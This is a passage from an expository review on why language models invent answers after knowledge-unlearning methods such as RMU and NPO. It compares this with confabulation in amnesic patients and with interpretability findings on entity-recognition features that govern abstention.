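Newer models still tend to invent answers when no right one is available. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models 270 programming requests that no correct program could satisfy. The models wrote code with no basis in reality in 54% of cases, refused in 31%, and found a sensible way out in the remaining 15%, for example by correcting a misspelled name. Only one of 1,547 responses to solvable requests was an unjustified refusal, so the models weren't refusing out of a general reluctance to risk a wrong answer, or refusing everything difficult.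 Models that invented more on the impossible requests also tended to invent more on the solvable ones (a correlation of 0.64). An impossible request differs from a removed fact because nobody could know the answer, and these requests concerned code rather than biography. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the 74% is merely a quirk of an old Llama model.

### Abstention before and after removal

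If abstention depended on what knowledge a model had, successfully removing that knowledge should make the model abstain much more often. Gu and colleagues tested this directly, mainly with Zephyr-7B, an open conversational model, and the biology part of the WMDP benchmark. They used the benchmark's four-option multiple-choice questions to check whether the knowledge was gone. To measure abstention, they posed about 1,200 questions in free form and counted the replies that refused or expressed uncertainty. They used two prompts, one of which told the model to refuse if it didn't know the answer or wasn't confident.

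The models still answered most questions after losing much of their knowledge of the material. The original model abstained on 1.85% of the questions, and on 1.36% after RMU, which Gu and colleagues found effective at removing the knowledge. Maximum-entropy training raised the rate only to 3.58%, and BLUR, a later variant of RMU, raised it to 8.76%. The reminder to refuse helped little.

The safest reading of RMU's figures is that the model almost never abstained, before or after. The apparent fall from 1.85% to 1.36% is a change from about 22 answers to about 16, out of 1,200. Gu and colleagues also counted abstentions by searching for phrases such as "I don't know" or words such as "unclear". When they checked this search against GPT-4.1-mini's judgement on 4,000 answers, it had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that weren't refusals, an error rate that could account for every abstention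 in both groups.

### A placebo for "I don't know"

A seemingly simpler way to measure abstention is to add "I don't know" as a fifth option on a multiple-choice test and count how often the model picks it. On this measure, gradient ascent and NPO looked far better than the other methods. Gu and colleagues suspected that the models weren't responding to the option's meaning, so they kept it in fifth place but replaced its text with an irrelevant sentence such as "I like the weather in California." If a model picks "I don't know" because it lacks the answer, it should stop picking the fifth option once the text changes.

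In a second set of experiments, the NPO model chose an irrelevant sentence about as often as "I don't know" (71.12% and 71.01% of the time). The original model chose the irrelevant sentence less often than "I don't know" (2.36% and 12.14%), so it did respond to the meaning. These experiments used Llama-3-8B according to the table's caption, but Qwen3-8B according to the text.

One variant of NPO chose each of the two options exactly 57.14% of the time, which is four sevenths, and Gu and colleagues list seven ways of formatting the question. The spread they report across formats also matches that of a model that always picked the fifth option in four of the formats and never in the other three. If that is what happened, the answer depended only on the format and not on the text of the option.

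As a further control, they shuffled the options so that the special one could appear anywhere from A to E. A model that picks at random from five options chooses each one 20% of the time.

| Model, options shuffled | Chose "I don't know" | Chose the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.87% | 3.69% |
| RMU | 18.32% | 15.51% |
| NPO | 19.24% | 17.65% |
| Trained to abstain | 22.36% | 19.61% |

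NPO's model no longer appeared honest once the option's position varied. Both of its figures are near chance, so the model had been avoiding the first four positions or favouring the last. RMU's model did little better. The original model picked the special option least often, presumably because it usually chose one of the real answers, but it was the only one in the table that picked "I don't know" clearly more often than a remark about the weather. Even the model trained to abstain in conversation showed almost no such difference here.

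### Broken text and first-token entropy

Gu and colleagues examined the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply, because in a multiple-choice test that token is the answer. After gradient ascent or NPO, the model concentrated probability on a few, often irrelevant tokens, which made the entropy very low. The original model and the RMU model had flatter distributions.

Low entropy usually means that a model is sure of its answer, but here it accompanied an answer that had little to do with the question. This helps distinguish broken text from confabulation. A model that confabulates still processes the question and produces something that could answer it, such as an occupation or a description of a drug. In the broken models, one token could be the most likely output almost regardless of the question.

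The models' other abilities fit this account. On a set of general-knowledge questions, Zephyr gave 1,591 correct answers before removal and 1,597 after RMU, and it still followed instructions 98.4% of the time. After NPO, it gave 53 correct answers and followed no instructions. Apart from the missing knowledge, the RMU model still worked well, so it could produce a believable false answer, whereas the NPO model could hardly produce any answer.

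Entropy alone is not enough, however. A healthy model that knows a fact also has low entropy, and Yuan and colleagues' method, which aims to maximize entropy, also ended in broken text. Researchers also have to check which tokens are most probable and whether they change with the question.

NPO broke Gu and colleagues' model, but Peleg and colleagues' NPO models gave readable answers at least three quarters of the time. The two groups used different models, data and training settings, and Peleg and colleagues found that higher learning rates improved forgetting but weakened the model's other abilities. The strength of the training probably matters as much as the choice of loss. Light training with NPO leaves some facts in place, stronger training produces fluent falsehoods, and too much produces nonsense.

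### Masked knowledge

Abstention can also mislead, because a model that answers "I don't know" may still retain the fact. Yuan and colleagues trained a model to give that answer to questions about two TOFU authors. Afterwards, the model still gave the words of the correct answers an average probability of about 0.72. Its replies shared only about 1% of their words with those answers, which by ordinary standards would indicate that the facts were gone.

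Both figures can be true because they measure different things. Word overlap depends on the text the model generates, which is largely determined by its opening words. The probability measure scores each word of the correct answer given the words before it, so a change in how the reply begins barely affects it. Since the training loss has no term for the old answer, training changed how the model begins its reply and left most of the rest intact.

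A multiple-choice question is answered with a letter, so the new opening has no chance to appear. In Gu and colleagues' second set of experiments, abstention training raised the rate of abstention in free answers from 5.92% to 15.01%, while accuracy on the multiple-choice questions barely changed, going from 71.09% to 70.70%. Zephyr also abstained more often and had high accuracy. Gu and colleagues conclude that this kind of training hides knowledge, and their results support this. A high rate of abstention is evidence that knowledge has been removed only if the model also does badly when tested in another form.

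The replies they taught the model included "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism," which declines a request as harmful rather than admitting ignorance. Their search for refusals counts both kinds of reply. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to withhold an answer without losing it, but it is a less pure test of "I don't know" than the method's name suggests. Yuan and colleagues' experiment doesn't have this problem, because its replies did profess ignorance.

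A model that gives false answers or nonsense may also still have the knowledge that developers tried to remove. When Peleg and colleagues used RMU with a simple training set to remove knowledge of the Challenger disaster, the model revealed only 4% of the facts in reply to direct questions. The share rose to 80% when they also counted replies to a second form of question. A false answer to a direct question therefore doesn't prove that the fact is gone, and neither does an abstention. Whether a model keeps abstaining when someone asks again depends on how developers train it.

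### Removal or added noise

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, try to distinguish a model that has lost a fact from one that has only learned competing falsehoods. They use entropy over the possible answers. A model that has really lost someone's birthplace should be about as uncertain as a model that never had the information. If training has only added noise, which they call obfuscation, probability will have moved from the true birthplace to a few false ones, and the model will be less uncertain than one that never had the information. The true birthplace may still be among its most probable answers.

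They tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on real people who have Wikipedia articles, two people at a time. For obfuscation, they used a later version of the *Who's Harry Potter?* method, which trains the model on passages about unrelated people with the target's name inserted. Their own method trains the model to give every option in multiple-choice questions about the target the same probability, while keeping its answers about other people unchanged. They then asked open questions, yes-or-no questions and multiple-choice questions with five options.

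| Test | Original model | Obfuscation | Flattened options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains on open questions | 0% | 9% | 93% |
| Says "yes" to true statements | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| Says "yes" to false statements | 30–48% | 100% | 58–66% |
| Correct on multiple choice (chance is 20%) | 74% | 37% | 19% |
| Entropy on multiple choice (maximum 1.61) | 0.18 | 1.10 | 1.61 |

The obfuscated model confabulated freely. It said that Benedetto Varchi, a sixteenth-century Florentine writer, was born in New York City. The model with flattened options replied that it couldn't find any information on him.

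The obfuscated model accepted every statement about its targets, true or false, because it had learned to say "yes" whenever the person's name came up. Its yes-or-no answers therefore don't show what it knows. The multiple-choice results are better evidence that some knowledge survived, since the average accuracy of 37% is well above chance. Accuracy varied widely, though. For one pair of people it fell from 100% to 18%, while for another it rose from 49% to 72%, so the model was better at picking out the truth about the second pair after the "removal" than before.

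The flattened model reached maximum entropy on multiple choice, but it was trained to do exactly that in the same format, so the other two tests are better evidence of whether the effect carries over. On yes-or-no questions, its uncertainty was close to that of a coin toss, although it accepted true statements somewhat more often than false ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that some clues remain in the names themselves, which can hint at a nationality. With only 23 true statements in the test, it's hard to tell whether anything more was left. Sun and colleagues also concede that their two categories have no clear boundary, since a model that had seen enough contradictory noise would end up with no preference at all.

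The 93% abstention rate is partly a result of selection, because Sun and colleagues adjusted the learning rate until the model refused to write about the target. But their loss contains no example of a refusal, so the model must have learned to say it had no information during Llama-3.1's earlier training, and the flattening seems to have triggered that habit. Sun and colleagues assume that a good modern model will refuse when it lacks an answer, and they treat refusal as a sign that the knowledge has gone. TOFU's reference model and Zephyr after RMU are counterexamples. The TOFU model lacked the facts completely and made up answers to most of the questions. The most likely explanation for the difference is what each model had learned to do with an unfamiliar name before any removal, but these experiments differ in too many other ways to settle it.

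## Why memory loss alone does not make patients confabulate

Many people with severe amnesia say that they don't remember, while others with equally poor memories give false answers or act on events that never happened. If memory loss were enough to cause confabulation, the patients with the worst memories should confabulate most. *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations* (Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod, 1996) cites two earlier studies that found no such correlation, and its own results from 16 patients also suggest there is none.

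All 16 patients studied by Schnider and colleagues had severe amnesia and could recall at most four words from a learned list after a delay. Six acted on false ideas at least once, which was the study's test for spontaneous confabulation, and the other ten never did. One of the six, a 58-year-old woman, walked out of a test session to watch her children playing on the terrace, although her children were all adults. The study measured provoked confabulation separately, by counting the false words that patients added when they recalled the list. Either kind could occur without the other. The woman who left to watch her children added no false words, while another patient added 37 but knew where she was and never confabulated in conversation.

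The spontaneous confabulators also remembered about as much as the other patients. They did about as well at spotting repeated pictures in a long series, and some scored in the normal range. Patients who added more false words when recalling a word list also tended to recall more of the correct ones (a correlation of 0.76 for recall after a delay). Schnider and colleagues suggest that a patient who searches a poor memory more widely finds more right and wrong words. Eleven of the 16 patients recalled nothing after the delay, so this correlation depends heavily on the other five. Still, it is hard to reconcile with any theory in which false answers simply replace missing ones.

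Researchers disagree about whether complete memory loss rules out confabulation. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* claims that patients do not confabulate if they have lost the whole hippocampus, a structure needed to form new memories, on both sides of the brain. It cites a review of 79 confabulating patients, none of whom had hippocampal damage. On this view, patients without a hippocampus have lost all sense of a personal past and future, whereas confabulators still have that sense but it works badly. Schnider rejects the claim because some patients who act on false ideas have extensive hippocampal damage. Both sides still look for a cause of confabulation other than the memory loss itself.

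### Knowing that an answer is missing

To say "I don't remember", a patient needs to be able to tell that the answer is missing. Researchers study this ability through the feeling of knowing. *The neural basis of metacognitive ability* (Fleming and Dolan, 2012) describes the usual procedure. Participants try to answer general-knowledge questions. For each question they fail, they predict whether they could pick the right answer from a list, and then they try to do so. Their feeling of knowing is accurate if they mostly recognise the answers they expected to recognise and miss the others.

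In 1986, Arthur Shimamura and Larry Squire compared these predictions in patients with Korsakoff syndrome and patients with other forms of amnesia. The two groups recognised answers about equally well, but the Korsakoff patients predicted poorly while the others predicted accurately. Fleming and Dolan point out that people who do better on a task usually also judge their own performance better, so if the groups had not been matched on recognition, worse memory could have explained the worse predictions. The likely explanation is damage to the frontal lobes, which is common in Korsakoff syndrome. Later studies found that patients with frontal damage but no amnesia also judge their memories poorly.

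The experiment separates losing a memory from losing the ability to judge what one remembers. It is less direct evidence about confabulation because it grouped patients by diagnosis rather than by whether they confabulated, and many but not all Korsakoff patients confabulate.

A second experiment complicates the evidence. In *Long-Term Memory in Amnesia*, Shimamura and Squire (1988) had ten amnesic patients, six of them with Korsakoff syndrome, read 20 sentences such as "At the fair, Sarah lost her keys." An hour later, the patients had to supply the last word of each sentence and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers tested healthy volunteers and people with a history of alcoholism one to two weeks after reading, so that they would have forgotten about as much as the patients. The patients recalled 30% of the words, the healthy volunteers 21%, and the people with a history of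 alcoholism 20%.

All the groups were more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, and the patients' ratings distinguished the two about as well as those of the people who had waited longer. The Korsakoff patients did no worse at this than the other amnesic patients. In a follow-up with more practice, the patients were somewhat more confident in their wrong answers than the controls were, but their ratings still distinguished correct answers from wrong ones to some extent.

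Korsakoff patients can therefore judge an answer fairly well once they have given it, even though they are bad at predicting whether they will recognise one. Shimamura and Squire suggest that prediction takes more inference and a more elaborate search of memory, which frontal damage may impair. Fleming and Dolan describe a study with a similar split, in which damage to the right ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, made feelings of knowing less accurate but left confidence ratings intact. Knowing what one knows therefore probably involves several abilities, and a patient can lose one and keep another.

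The 1988 experiment also shows that people with good judgement may still answer when they are unsure. Shimamura and Squire encouraged everyone to guess, and participants answered about 95% of the questions in the first experiment. The patients got only 30% right, so they must have answered roughly two thirds of the questions wrongly. These wrong answers were mostly guesses rather than confabulations, because the patients could tell that they were less sure of them. Without the confidence ratings, however, their answers would have looked much like those of someone who confabulates.

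### Do patients fill gaps to avoid embarrassment?

One of the oldest explanations of confabulation is Bonhoeffer's "confabulation of embarrassment", in which a patient covers a gap in memory. If patients have a general urge to fill gaps, they should also invent answers to questions that nobody could answer.

Schnider and colleagues tested this with 30 questions, half of them about people, places and words that do not exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "What is a water-cove?" Their only instruction to patients was to answer as well as they could.

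| Group | People tested | Mean fake questions answered (of 15) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy controls | 12 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Spontaneous confabulators | 5 | 3.2 | 1 |
| Other amnesic patients | 10 | 1.1 | 0 |

The differences were not statistically significant, and patients who answered more fake questions did not tend to add more false words to the list. Schnider and colleagues conclude that an indiscriminate urge to fill gaps is not a common cause of either kind of confabulation. But the test included only five spontaneous confabulators, so it could easily have missed a large difference. The mean, median and range of their scores imply that the five patients answered 0, 0, 1, 7 and 8 fake questions. Three of them behaved like healthy people, while the other two answered about half the questions. Gap-filling therefore does not explain confabulation in general, but it may explain it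 in some patients.

Confabulating patients can also abstain when asked about their own past. According to *A neurophenomenological model*, they typically say "I don't know" when asked what they did on 13 March 1985, even if they answer falsely about yesterday. This is good evidence against a general urge to answer, but weaker evidence against embarrassment as the cause. Nobody expects to remember an arbitrary date decades ago, and not knowing an imaginary princess is hardly embarrassing either. Forgetting one's own wedding might be embarrassing. Perhaps nothing comes to mind for that date, so patients have no false memory to accept.

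Not every patient abstains on such questions. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* describes a man, C, who gave an unusual number of false answers to questions about his past when the right response was "I don't know". An earlier patient of the same research group had done the same. C also did badly on tests of word-finding and of switching between rules, so his difficulty may have been in rejecting answers as well as in remembering.

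The evidence for the gap-filling idea is strongest for momentary confabulations, the kind prompted by conversation. *Forms of confabulation* (Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues, 2012) studied 29 amnesic patients and counted their momentary confabulations with a questionnaire about their lives, general knowledge, and sense of time and place. Patients who produced more of them also tended to answer more fake questions, but this association rests on very few people. The paper lists both scores for 15 patients. The three who confabulated most, between 12 and 21 times, each answered at least one fake question, and only one of the other twelve did.

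Even if the association is real, it doesn't show that patients answer because they are embarrassed. A patient who accepts whatever comes to mind would also answer questions about Princess Lolita, without wanting to hide anything. Nahum and colleagues conclude that momentary confabulations probably have several causes, since they were also associated with poor mental flexibility and with performance on one test of whether patients could tell current from outdated information.

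### Are confabulations wishful?

Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues developed a related theory that motives bias what amnesic patients recall. They based it on the pleasant content of many confabulations, according to Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016) in *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*. For example, a patient may find it more bearable to believe he still has a job than to know he is disabled and in hospital. Another team found a similar bias when confabulating patients falsely recalled or recognised material in tests.

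However, some confabulations are distressing for the patient. One man in the study by Nahum and colleagues believed that his wife and daughter had recently died and that he had to arrange their funeral, although both visited him regularly. Many other confabulations are routine. Liverani and colleagues note that patients who act on false ideas typically think they have business meetings or family obligations, which are not obviously more pleasant than reality.

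Liverani and colleagues also tested whether pleasant content had an effect in 19 healthy people. Participants had to say whether each picture had already appeared in the current series, regardless of whether they had seen it in an earlier series. The brain response associated with rejecting pictures from the earlier series was about the same for pleasant and neutral pictures. This is only indirect evidence, because none of the participants confabulated and seeing a pleasant picture, such as a landscape, is different from wishing for something in one's own life.

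The motivational theory may still help explain which false memory comes to mind. If pleasant memories are easier to retrieve, patients will report them more often. But healthy people also recall pleasant memories that don't answer the question, and they usually reject them, so the theory must also explain why patients accept theirs.

### Retrieval monitoring, step by step

Theories of retrieval monitoring try to explain why patients accept false memories. Burgess and Shallice proposed one in 1996, Moscovitch and Melo another in 1997, and Gilboa and colleagues developed the latter further in 2006. As Nahum and colleagues summarise this last line of work, a patient first retrieves a faulty memory and then fails to reject it. The theories use different terms, but together they suggest roughly this sequence:

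1. A question provides a cue. Some cues lead straight to an answer, as when someone asks for your sister's name. Others require a search, as when someone asks how you spent last Tuesday, and you have to work out what kind of memory would answer the question.
2. Memory returns a candidate answer. It may be the right memory, part of another one, or a habit.
3. A fast feeling of rightness signals whether the candidate fits, before the person has consciously examined it.
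4. A slower check compares the candidate with other things the person knows and asks whether it makes sense.
5. The person gives the answer, searches again or says "I don't know."

A case from *A neurophenomenological model* shows how this might go wrong. A doctor asked a 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff syndrome how her disease had begun. She said she'd had a sore throat and couldn't go to school, so her mother had called the doctor. Her answer matches the cue because it describes the start of an illness, and it might well have felt right to her for that reason. The slower check should have rejected it because she was far too old to be in school.

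In an amnesic patient who does not confabulate, the second step often fails but the checks still work, so the patient either finds nothing or rejects the bad candidate. Confabulation requires both a bad candidate and a failure to reject it. On this account, amnesia makes confabulation more likely by producing more bad candidates, but does not cause it by itself.

The theories differ over where confabulation starts. Burgess and Shallice emphasize the first step, in which a person specifies what to look for, so a vague search can produce a false memory before any check begins. Moscovitch and Melo distinguish memories that a cue brings up automatically from those that require a deliberate search, and they attribute the search and the later checking to the frontal lobes. Gilboa and colleagues divide the checking into a fast feeling of rightness and a slower examination of the memory. A patient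 with a strong but misplaced feeling of rightness may never examine the memory.

An interviewer prompted Henry, the man who said he had been married for four months, to examine his account. *Stranger than Fiction* calls his claim about the marriage a primary confabulation and his story about adopted children a secondary one, because he made up the story to defend the claim. Henry agreed that his story was a little strange, but when the interviewer told him that his records showed a marriage of more than 30 years, he did not find that any more reasonable. Even with someone else prompting him, he seems to have noticed the contradiction without giving up the belief, so a check that detects a problem is not enough unless it also changes the answer.

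The main experiments tested whether confabulating patients make more errors when a task requires them to search their memory and judge what they find. Moscovitch and Melo gave patients cue words and asked for related personal experiences and historical events. Gilboa and colleagues asked patients to retell fairy tales and Bible stories. Nahum and colleagues report that the confabulating patients gave more false details in both experiments.

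Confabulations about historical events and stories are not about the patient's own life, so they count against the view that memory confabulations always concern a patient's own past or plans. They also count against any theory that explains all confabulations as real experiences placed at the wrong time. They are the closest clinical parallel to a language model's false answers, which usually concern public facts.

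But researchers cannot tell from a false detail which step failed. A patient who adds an invented brother to a Bible story may have stored the story badly, searched for the wrong thing or failed to reject a wrong answer. The fast feeling of rightness is especially hard to observe, since researchers mostly infer it from the answer it is supposed to explain. The results fit the theory but do not establish each step in it.

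### Schnider's objection

Schnider and colleagues found that spontaneous confabulators did no worse than other amnesic patients on three tests of executive functions, which include planning, switching between tasks and holding back an automatic response. If confabulation comes from weak frontal control, patients who confabulate should do badly on these tests, because they are standard measures of that control. The tests asked patients to list words, invent designs, or name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Patients who added more false words in the memory test tended to be somewhat better at listing words (a correlation of 0.51).

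Later studies by the same group found the same thing when comparing patients with about equally severe amnesia. Schnider therefore attributes behaviourally spontaneous confabulation to a more specific failure, in which patients cannot tell whether a memory applies to the present. In this account, the brain makes that distinction within a fraction of a second, before any deliberate monitoring.

Supporters of retrieval monitoring can reasonably reply that these tests do not measure the process they think has failed. Naming colours requires a person to suppress an automatic response, but not to decide whether a memory is true, so a patient could do well on it and still accept false memories. However, supporters then need a separate test that does measure the failed process. Counting false details in fairy tales is not fully independent, because those details are themselves the kind of error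 that the theory is meant to explain.

A second reply is that Schnider's objection applies mainly to patients who act on their false ideas. Nahum and colleagues found that momentary confabulations were associated with poor mental flexibility, and they cite earlier studies of mixed groups of patients in which those with worse executive function had more of these confabulations. Such correlations may partly reflect more extensive brain damage, which would impair many abilities at once. Still, the objection is weakest for momentary confabulations, the type that a chatbot's false answer most resembles. Nahum and colleagues also regard Schnider's theory as compatible with the main ideas of retrieval monitoring, so the dispute is partly about which check fails and how early it operates.

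### Three predictions for models

The findings in patients suggest three predictions about language models after knowledge removal. These predictions assume that something in a model acts as a check. The experiments by Yuan, Gu, Sun and their colleagues are relevant, but none of those teams set out to test the predictions.

1. A system that loses a fact but keeps a working check will abstain. This follows from the amnesic patients who have lost memories but can still judge what they know. It holds only if the system is free to act on the check, since patients who could tell their good answers from their bad ones still answered almost everything when the researchers encouraged them to guess. After removal, Sun and colleagues' model nearly always abstained on open questions, and Gu and colleagues' RMU model almost never did. That contrast doesn't settle the matter, because neither team measured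 the check separately from the abstention it was supposed to cause. A better experiment would first measure how well a model's confidence separates right from wrong answers on topics that the removal leaves alone. If models with a good check, and permission to abstain, still made up answers about removed facts, the prediction would be wrong.

2. False answers will cluster where the subject is familiar but the detail is missing. A confabulation needs a candidate, and a familiar subject supplies one. Confabulating patients usually abstain about an arbitrary date in 1985, which probably brings nothing to mind, but may answer falsely about their illness or their marriage. Fleming and Dolan describe one possible reason. On some theories, people judge whether they know an answer from indirect cues, such as how easily related information comes to mind, so a familiar question can feel answerable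 when the answer is gone. For models, this implies that removing a few facts about a well-known person should produce more false answers to questions about those facts than removing everything about that person. Yuan and colleagues' reference model fits this only in part, because the type of question was familiar to it but the authors' names were not. A proper test would therefore have to vary the familiarity of the person and the familiarity of the type of question separately.

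3. Confidence in false answers will track accuracy poorly, which means that a model will often be about as confident in a false answer as in a correct one. This has the weakest clinical support of the three. Korsakoff patients predicted their recognition badly, but they rated their answers fairly well after giving them. The prediction is therefore safer for a model's judgement before it answers than for its confidence afterwards, and researchers should measure both. One suitable measure, which Fleming and Dolan describe, amounts to the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information, and 1 means that it separates the two perfectly. Because this value usually falls when a system knows less, the comparison should be with a model that gets about as many answers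 right but has never undergone removal, just as Shimamura and Squire compared their patients with people who had had two weeks to forget. If the two models scored the same, the missing knowledge would be enough to explain the poor confidence. If the unlearned model scored lower, the removal had probably damaged its judgement as well.

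## How a model judges whether it knows the answer

The three predictions assume that something in a model checks whether it has an answer. Researchers have found signals inside models, as they process a question, that could serve as this check. The best-studied signals respond to whether the subject of the question is familiar, but a model can recognize a subject without having the fact needed to answer.

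### Recognising a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for these signals in Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks each of the model's internal representations down into a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. A feature is a direction in the space of representations. Each feature is inactive on most inputs, and researchers guess what it stands for from the inputs that activate it.

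The team asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they dropped the rest. They then scored every feature:

separation score = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

Some features scored high for all four kinds of entity. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". Another, which scored high in the opposite direction, was active on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and on "20 Angry Men", a film that does not exist. In the smaller of the two Gemma models, the scores levelled off around layer 9 of 26.

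To test whether these features affect the model's answers, the team added a multiple of a feature's direction d to the representation x:

x_new = x + α × d

Adding the "unknown" feature made the smaller chat model abstain on nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Altering the weights so that no part of the model could write in that feature's direction made it abstain much less often than usual. Adding the "known" feature lowered the abstention rate only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up basketball player it had previously declined to discuss. The added vectors were large, about twice the length of the representation itself. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

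The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before any instruction tuning, yet their features controlled whether the chat model declined to answer. Pretraining apparently produces the recognition signal, and later tuning connects it to "I don't know". A model without that tuning could detect that a name is unfamiliar and still make up an answer.

The "unknown" feature also interferes with recall. Attention heads copy information from one token to another, and some of them normally move facts about an entity from its name to the end of the question. Ferrando and colleagues found that the "unknown" feature makes these heads attend less to the name.

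Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Haiku declines to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active whenever a user asks a question, and the model answers only if features for familiar people and subjects suppress that group.

Anthropic's researchers demonstrated this with an unknown name, Michael Batkin. When they had the model continue the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the assistant which sport Batkin plays, it replied that it could not find a record of him. The same question about Michael Jordan activated the "known" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "basketball".

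The researchers then forced the "known" features on, and the model assigned Batkin a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of a sport.

The two studies differ on which signal has the most influence on whether the model answers. Activating Haiku's "unknown name" features was not enough to make it decline the question about Jordan, whereas the corresponding intervention made Gemma decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Gemma's results show that an "unknown" signal can trigger abstention, which is compatible with abstention being the default but doesn't establish it. Anthropic also warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that tracing even a short prompt takes hours of human work.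 The account of Haiku therefore rests on a few worked examples.

### A familiar name with a missing fact

In one of those examples, Anthropic's researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it said it could not confidently name one.

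Karpathy's name had activated several of the "known" features that Jordan's name activates, though more weakly, and these suppressed the "can't answer" features. Batson's name had activated none of those "known" features. With the "can't answer" features suppressed, the model had to produce a title, and a famous paper on deep learning is a reasonable guess for a deep-learning researcher. In the part of the network they traced, the researchers found nothing that checked whether the model had information about a paper by Karpathy.

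When the researchers suppressed the "known" features strongly enough in the Karpathy question, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer. When they forced the "known" features on in the Batson question, the model invented a paper, and the effect grew as they forced the features on more strongly. So recognizing the name contributed to the false answer, at least in this case.

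Some theories of the feeling of knowing similarly hold that people may feel able to answer a question because its subject is familiar. The signal in a model doesn't depend on the stored fact being true. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a follow-up across several languages, reports that Gemma confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic, and that steering with the entity features also works on this false belief.

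### Does recognition survive a removal?

If a developer removed the occupation of a person's father from a model like Haiku, but the model still recognised the person's name, the "known" features would keep suppressing abstention and the model would name some other occupation. This could explain why removal so often leads to confabulation, but it is an inference, because neither Ferrando and colleagues nor Anthropic removed any facts from their models.

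Indirect evidence suggests that a model can still recognize a subject after losing the facts about it. In *ShadowBench (2026)*, the main removal target was Elon Musk. After a single pass of training, the model's answers shared almost no words with the correct ones, which would usually count as successful forgetting. But the model still named Musk in its reasoning on the benchmark's questions. The measure of this leakage stayed near 1.0 and fell only once training had damaged the model's general abilities.

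The researchers also tested whether a model needs to name the person in its reasoning to answer correctly. They took 50 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly and told it to reason without mentioning the person's name. Accuracy fell from 100% to 63%. Some of the fall could be due to selection, since a few of the original answers may have been lucky, and banning a name may disrupt reasoning in other ways. Still, the result suggests that the model used its recognition of the person to find the answer.

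Recognition is even more likely to survive when the removal method doesn't change the weights. *LEMUR* (Zhong, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for models that reason about images, which intervenes only while the model is writing. It keeps a list of tokens for each person's private details. When the model starts to put probability on those tokens, the method sets it to zero and scales up the rest in proportion. It also steers the text towards the image and towards stock phrases such as "I'm not sure". For one model, this cut accuracy on fill-in questions about the forgotten people from 16% to 1%, and the share of reasoning traces that revealed a private detail from 62% to 11%.

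The method leaves the weights unchanged and blocks only particular details, so the model should still recognise the person's face. The method partly relies on this, since it detects a private detail by the probability that the model begins to give it. Unless the model gives a stock phrase instead, proportional rescaling favours the next most plausible detail, as in the example of the civil engineer and the teacher. Zhong and colleagues' measures count true details and rate fluency, so they do not distinguish an invented detail from an admission of ignorance.

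Other researchers try to remove the recognition that remains after unlearning. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures (2026)* argues that a method that targets a model's output can suppress an answer about a person but leave a trace of that person inside the network. Its method finds the pattern of activity linked to the person and trains the model to weaken it.

*Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models (2025)* comes closest to connecting removal with the features that Ferrando and colleagues found. It identifies "known" features from entities in sources such as Wikipedia and "unknown" features from entities the model has never seen, such as TOFU's invented authors, and it manipulates both during removal. Manipulating these features to remove knowledge doesn't show how gradient ascent or NPO affects them. Measuring that effect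 would show directly whether recognition survives those methods.

Making a person look unknown to a model could also hide facts without deleting them. In Gemma, the "unknown" feature reduces the attention that retrieves facts from a name, so a model might abstain because it can no longer retrieve a fact still stored in its weights. Developers who use this approach would need to test for hidden knowledge as carefully as those who train a model to say "I don't know".

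### A separate judgement about the answer

Recognising a subject is only one clue to whether a model can answer. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, measure the judgement itself. They ask a model whether it can answer a question correctly, and compare the probabilities of the two replies:

J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

They call this a functional feeling of knowing, meaning only that the model's behaviour resembles the human judgement.

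To find where in the network the model's judgement of whether it knows the answer forms, Fu and colleagues scrambled its representation of the question's subject. They then restored the original representations one layer at a time and measured how far the judgement recovered. In six Qwen2.5 models, the recovery was greatest about two thirds of the way through the network. Earlier research on other models located stored facts in the middle layers, which Fu and colleagues put at around one third of the way through. The late peak does not seem to depend on the exact wording of the yes-or-no question. In the model with 7 billion weights, it was at layer 20 or 21 of 28 for all six versions.

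The effect may appear in late layers partly because of the test. The model has to produce "yes" or "no" at the end of the prompt, and the late effect came mainly from the tokens there. Restoring the question's tokens had most of its effect in early and middle layers. But the training results also linked judgement to later layers. Teaching the model facts mostly changed weights in the early and middle layers, whereas training its judgement mostly changed later ones.

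If a model stores facts and judges whether it knows them in partly different layers, a method could change one without updating the other. RMU, for instance, leaves the later layers unchanged, so a judgement formed there would be computed from scrambled representations with weights suited to the original ones. Fu and colleagues didn't test this, but they tested what happens to the judgement when a model learns new facts.

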